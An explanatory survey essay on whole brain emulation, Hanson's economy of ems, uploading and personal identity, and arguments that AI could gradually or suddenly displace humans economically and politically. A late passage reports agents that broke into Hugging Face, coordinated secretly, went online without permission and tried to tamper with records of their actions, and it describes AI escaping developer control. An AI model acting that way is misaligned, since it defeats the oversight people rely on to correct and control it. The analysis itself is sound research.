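Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, and his colleagues used this map to model nearly the whole fly brain. In their model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, to make the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis respond realistically to sugar. Of the model's 164 predictions about matters such as feeding and grooming, 91 percent agreed with experiments on real flies.

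The result is impressive for such a simple model, but the model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, while a real brain is always active. The model has no body, no direct electrical connections between neurons and almost none of the chemical signals that change an animal's state, for example when it is hungry. It also cannot learn, which an emulated person would have to do in almost any job.

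Other models include some of the missing parts. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The network reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-detecting cells, but only when its wiring matched the fly's. Other teams have built simulated flies that walk and fly realistically, although an ordinary neural network controls most of their movements.

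The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS project, which published it in 2025, also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so scientists can compare wiring with behaviour. The sample has almost as many neurons as a fly's whole brain and about ten times as many synapses. As of January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of its *axons*, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

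Models of mammal brains are further from emulation than their size suggests. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, and their activity resembled that of living rats. But software had estimated the connections from how close the simulated fibres came to each other, so the model did not represent any particular rat. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from mice. It predicts how mouse neurons will respond to new videos, but it does not use the brain's wiring.

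A simulation's size alone is an especially poor guide to progress toward brain emulation. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, and the program generated made-up connections between neurons as needed.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A map of a brain's wiring may explain little by itself. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but today's models reproduce only its basic behaviours. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong each connection is. Nobody has yet read a memory from such a map. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first person to do so.

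Recordings of living brains could supply much of the missing information, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Mouse brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The researchers see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million of a mouse's neurons. To emulate a mouse or human brain, scientists would therefore have to learn from small animals how structure determines function, then hope that the same rules apply to much larger brains.

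The next table shows how much work remains. Its last two columns give the number of neurons multiplied by the cost of mapping one, first at roughly $100, as in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and then at $1.

| Brain | Neurons | Share mapped, by volume | Images, in terabytes | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | 80 | $14 million | $140,000 |
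| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | 1 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | 2 to 2.8 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

Mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated, so $100 each may be too low. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing.

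Better AI is now reducing the cost of corrections. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards about $1 by 2030. The cost took about forty years to fall from $16,500 to $100, and it would now have to fall by almost the same proportion in five. That is possible if software takes over nearly all the checking, but it would be much faster than the past decline.

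Computers are probably a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, a model of a whole human brain would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the best current AI chips. Those chips could not run a model that also tracked chemistry, and nobody knows yet whether brain emulation would require that.

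### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson used ordinary economics to work out what would happen if emulation became cheap. He calls an emulated person an *em*.

If an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work is worth $30 an hour, any firm can make money by running another copy. As firms add copies, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. Biological humans cannot live on $1 an hour, so they would have to live on property and investments, and those who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state. Hanson expects that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people.

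Copying would also remove a limit on growth. Today, buying more machines helps less and less because the number of workers grows slowly. In an em economy, factories could produce workers as well as machines, so both could grow together. Hanson expects his next growth mode, in which the economy doubles monthly, to begin this way.

He thinks a typical em might run at about 1,000 times human speed. It would experience a year in about nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. A calendar month would feel like 83 years. An economy that doubled every month would be growing explosively by human standards, but the ems working in it would experience growth of only about 0.8 percent per subjective year, slower than in most economies today.

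Even by the least demanding estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, running one em at 1,000 times human speed would take about as much computing power as a thousand Frontier supercomputers. Hanson's scenario therefore requires far cheaper hardware as well as a successful scan.

Monthly doubling also seems too fast for an economy that has to build factories. Hanson answers that many of today's factories and machine shops can already produce goods worth as much as themselves within months, so the supply of labour is the main limit on growth. This is a good answer for simple machinery but a weaker one for ems, who depend on advanced chips, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

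Firms might also alter the copies until they were no longer recognisably human, which would make much of the book's social detail irrelevant. Hanson replies that the brain is too complex for anyone to redesign it soon, so early ems would differ from people only in small ways. That fits the idea that emulation doesn't require understanding how the brain works, but firms could still try random changes on millions of copies and keep the changes that made the copies work harder. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it.

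Many readers found the scenario horrifying. Hanson points out that most people in history lived near subsistence and still valued their lives. He adds that ems need never be hungry or ill and could have luxurious virtual homes. But a firm could delete an em as easily as copy it, so an em's comfort would depend on laws that protect ems, or on comfortable ems doing better work.

### Whether a copy would be conscious

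This can matter to the ems only if they have experiences. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how a brain could be either.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person behaves normally throughout. If the finished machine has no experiences, the person's experiences must have either stopped suddenly or faded away. A sudden stop would mean that replacing a single neuron ended them all. If they faded, at some stage the person would still be thinking clearly, yet would insist that colours were vivid while hardly experiencing any. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably survive the replacement.

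Searle believes consciousness would gradually disappear, whatever the person went on saying. People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, but their judgement is impaired, while the person in Chalmers's example reasons as well as ever. Chalmers's argument suggests that an emulation would probably be conscious if every part worked exactly like the original, but it gives much less assurance about a rough copy.

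### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious copy might still be somebody else. Chalmers compares three ways of uploading a person, whom he calls Dave.

In *nondestructive* uploading, a scanner copies Dave's brain and leaves him unharmed. Dave and the copy then lead separate lives, so the copy is apparently not Dave. In *destructive* uploading, the scanner makes the same copy but kills him. It is hard to see how Dave's death could turn the copy into Dave, and this is the strongest reason to think that people do not survive destructive uploading.

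In *gradual* uploading, surgeons replace, say, 1 percent of Dave's brain with machine parts each month. He doesn't seem to die in any particular month, so after a hundred months he has apparently survived as a machine. If he can survive that, he should also survive a replacement that takes only a day or a minute. A very fast replacement is almost the same as destructive uploading, so Dave would seem to survive that too.

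Each argument has a weak point. The case against destructive uploading assumes that what happens to the original cannot affect whether the copy is Dave. Some philosophers reject this and hold that a person continues as their closest successor, so the copy could be Dave if the original is gone. The case for gradual uploading assumes that small changes never add up to a different person. Derek Parfit imagined replacing one person's cells with another's a few at a time. The result is clearly someone else, although no single step seems to make the difference.

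Chalmers would happily choose gradual uploading over life in an increasingly outdated brain, but is less sure about destructive uploading. But the more reassuring methods, gradual and nondestructive uploading, are also the hardest. Gradual replacement would require devices that could measure living neurons, take over their functions and connect seamlessly with the neurons around them. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is unlikely to come first, partly because anyone with such devices could more easily scan a brain by taking it apart. Nondestructive scanning might need a trillion tiny machines inside the brain. The first people to upload would therefore probably have to accept destructive uploading, which faces the strongest objection, or wait until after their natural death.

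None of this would prevent an intelligence explosion, because an em that was not Dave, or was not conscious, could still do Dave's job. But if ems are conscious, the welfare of an enormous number of workers is at stake. Schneider's fear about replacing the brain with chips also applies fully to anyone who uploads.

### Why trained AI will probably come first

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive before other human-level AI. He asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, which would leave plenty of time for emulation to come first. Progress since then has been much faster than those answers implied. The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Barnett all concern AI built by training.

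Training an AI model requires data and a way to score the results. It avoids the hardest parts of emulation, which are measuring a living brain and finding out which of its details matter. Each better model can also earn money to develop the next, while a partly finished emulation of a mouse has few buyers. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that several of the necessary technologies, such as scanning very large volumes of tissue, had little use outside emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

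AI could speed up work on brain emulation, as it already has with tracing neurons. But an AI able to solve neuroscience's remaining problems could probably do most other research too, so human-level AI would already have arrived. Emulation would then be less able to help people stay in control. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that copies of trusted people could provide more human thinking during that transition. This would require a working human emulation before superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. No existing model of any animal scores well on all ten of the measures that Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare such models.

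## Machines in place of human minds: succession and gradual displacement

If people cannot merge with machines or upload themselves in time, machines may take their place. Some writers welcome this, while others fear it will come about through ordinary competition, without anyone planning it. "Replacement" can mean anything from job loss to human extinction.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which machines have taken over from the human race. Humans pass on genes, but also culture, including a growing stock of knowledge in books and computers. He argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they can carry this culture forward without human bodies. Moravec regards such machines as our descendants.

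In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a possible future in which robots reason like humans by 2040 and go on to take over nearly all useful work. Governments tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. People use the vote, one of the few advantages they keep, to protect their pensions and to write laws directly into the companies' software. Anyone who wants to become a machine has to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth.

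In Moravec's scenario, the danger comes from machines that companies run in space. When a company fails, its machines there carry on without customers, taxes or human voters, and redesign themselves freely. In Platt's 1995 interview *Superhumanism*, Moravec said that such machines would eventually want Earth too, and that humanity would probably not last long. He didn't count this as extinction, because he saw the robots as a continuation of us, like a new generation of children. Roger Penrose called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific".

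The comparison with children depends on what the machines inherit. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expects them to share our goals and values. But in his account of life in space, machines constantly alter themselves, and those that fall behind are likely to be eaten, so the values that last will be the ones that help a machine compete. Moravec thinks decency would help, because trustworthy machines would find more partners. That gives machines a reason to treat each other well, but it gives little protection to humans, who would have almost nothing to offer as partners.

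### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI or AI-enhanced humans would inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
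3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

This is plausible but not inevitable. Countries don't need a world government to agree about one technology. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although that was easier because industry could develop substitutes. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power, since humans dominate other animals but the most intelligent humans rarely govern the rest.

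Sutton also encourages people to welcome their successors. He considers the arrival of intelligent beings designed by other intelligent beings one of the great stages of the universe, and says that we can choose whether to see them as our offspring. NUS News reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" in a lecture in Singapore, though he told Patel that succession could also turn out badly.

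Patel accepted all four steps but still saw reason to worry. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Kinship therefore doesn't make a successor desirable, and greater ability would only make a bad one more dangerous. Sutton answered that the present world is bad enough for him to be open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. Like a parent with a child, he would teach AI to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but would not plan its whole future.

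Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but he said that change should be voluntary. His own argument makes this hard to guarantee, because if succession is inevitable, people who don't want it cannot opt out.

Sutton also disagrees with Moravec about how to treat the machines in the meantime. Moravec has few qualms about keeping even superior robots in bondage, because engineers can build them to enjoy it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If he is right, Moravec's pension scheme would be hard to justify, since it depends on machines doing all the work and having no vote.

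### Wages when compute can do every job

Machines could also replace people without having ambitions of their own. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen to workers if compute could do every valuable job. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that each task eventually requires a fixed amount of compute and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

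He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include hospitality or live performance. Companies eventually automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

People can still earn money once compute can do their jobs, because the compute that would replace them has other uses. But no employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to do the same job with compute. If one unit of compute can replace one worker, and renting that unit costs the $30 an hour it could produce elsewhere, no worker will earn more than $30 an hour.

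| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total wages | Income from compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $300,000 | $3,000 | $297,000 | 1% |

In one scenario, the economy grows fiftyfold, but each worker still earns $30 an hour. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

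Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ calculations per second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these estimates, today's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If their total power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI computing power has recently, it would match the brains of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in about nine to thirteen years. This is only a rough guide, because the compute needed to replace a worker may be very different from the processing power of a brain.

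Fortune (2026) presented the paper as an argument that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. The limit on wages would still apply to such jobs, because if a performer's pay rose above the cost of an equally good machine, employers would switch to the machine.

### Comparative advantage and scarce land

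The principle of *comparative advantage* gives economists a standard reason to think that people will always find work. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each room it cleans, while a person gives up only one. The machine's owner therefore gains by hiring the person to clean for any wage worth less than ten reports a room. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which humans are like ants beside the machines but still worth trading with.

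Restrepo agrees that people can still do useful work, but not that a whole category of essential tasks will remain for humans alone. If it did, machine output would keep growing while human output stayed fixed and limited overall growth. Moving compute to the human tasks would then become worthwhile too.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. In the example, a person can earn at most the price of ten reports per room, and as reports get cheaper, that may no longer buy a meal. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their feed.

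Restrepo has a stronger argument for optimism. In his model, total wages never fall below their level before AI could do any of the work. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But the argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it.

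Suppose that, because land is fixed, output rises only with the square root of total compute, counting workers as compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then raises output tenfold, but the value of one more unit of compute falls to a tenth, and so do wages. Workers would be poorer in a much richer economy, much as Hanson expects of people without property in a world of ems.

Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land too. People do own the land as a group, but many own none and few own much.

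Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise further doubts. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today already benefit from partial automation and could still lose from the rest. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change the rules that decide who gets what. On the other hand, the supply of compute may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

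Wages change gradually if automation is limited by a shortage of compute, because companies automate one task after another as they can afford to, and workers have time to move to other work. If automation is limited by a lack of good algorithms, a new program can take over the last task in a profession almost overnight, and pay drops at once.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion. In Restrepo's model, growth settles at a constant rate even when AI does all the science, because he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate and that AI eventually stops getting more efficient.

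### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that gradual automation could deprive people of influence as well as income. At present the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them in ways such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence has always existed, so we rarely notice how much it protects us.

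Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive that money. Companies that insist on close human supervision of AI lose business to those that don't. Students and employers may stop investing in a skill before AI has mastered it, which would make people even easier to replace.

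A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. Chan and colleagues add that when machines do the work of government, a leader needs fewer people's cooperation to seize power. In culture, AI competes with people as artists and companions, and gives states new ways to influence what people believe. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For instance, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and then replace more workers.

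Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less control over where the economy is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, where Restrepo's guarantee fails, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

Technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier machines left people with the more complex part of the work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate, and AI may take over that part too.

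Kulveit and colleagues aren't confident that people would notice gradual disempowerment and stop it, because relative disempowerment would look like prosperity and the institutions people might use to resist would be changing at the same time. Making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, because an obedient system can still help a company replace its staff or lobby a government. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

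*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weakness if progress stalls while AI still needs people for much of the work. It matters less if AI first becomes good enough to replace most workers, because competition between companies could then complete the displacement without further technical advances.

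The argument is less convincing where it moves from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners keep their power, and a small group of humans rules. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. This is possible, but it needs more support than the claim that ordinary workers and voters would lose influence.

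Oil states offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. Moravec used Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as models for a comfortable retirement, since they share oil wealth widely and foreigners do much of the work. But ruling families hold most of the power in all three. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still depends on its citizens as workers and taxpayers. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work, but it can't show whether they would survive if the state hardly needed its citizens.

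### Losing control suddenly

Chan and colleagues describe a faster route, through an intelligence explosion. As AI takes over AI research, people lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI. A system with harmful goals could corrupt the development of its successors, or escape and form networks outside its developer's control that are hard to shut down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some of this behaviour. They were supposed to work separately but coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. With far more capable systems, the worst outcomes include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Chan and colleagues stress that this is uncertain, partly because AI may become superhuman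 in a few narrow fields long before it does in general, which would give people more time to respond.

### Work, decisions and survival

In a sudden loss of control, machines could start making the important decisions while people still did most of the world's work. Machines could also do the work while people kept control, as in Moravec's picture of a retired humanity. People would keep that control only as long as they had the legal authority to overrule the machines and understood enough to use it. Restrepo's model covers who does the work, but not who decides what the compute is used for.

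It is harder to tell who makes the decisions than who does the work. A minister who accepts every recommendation from an AI adviser still signs the laws. A better test of power is whether the minister could reject the advice and whether doing so would change anything. Sutton's four steps and most of *Gradual Disempowerment* are about power in this sense.

Machines could take over the work and the decisions without humans dying out. The Futurist (1999) reports that Moravec wondered whether people might end up like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets. Gorillas still exist despite humans' enormous power over them, but their survival depends heavily on whether people leave them enough forest.
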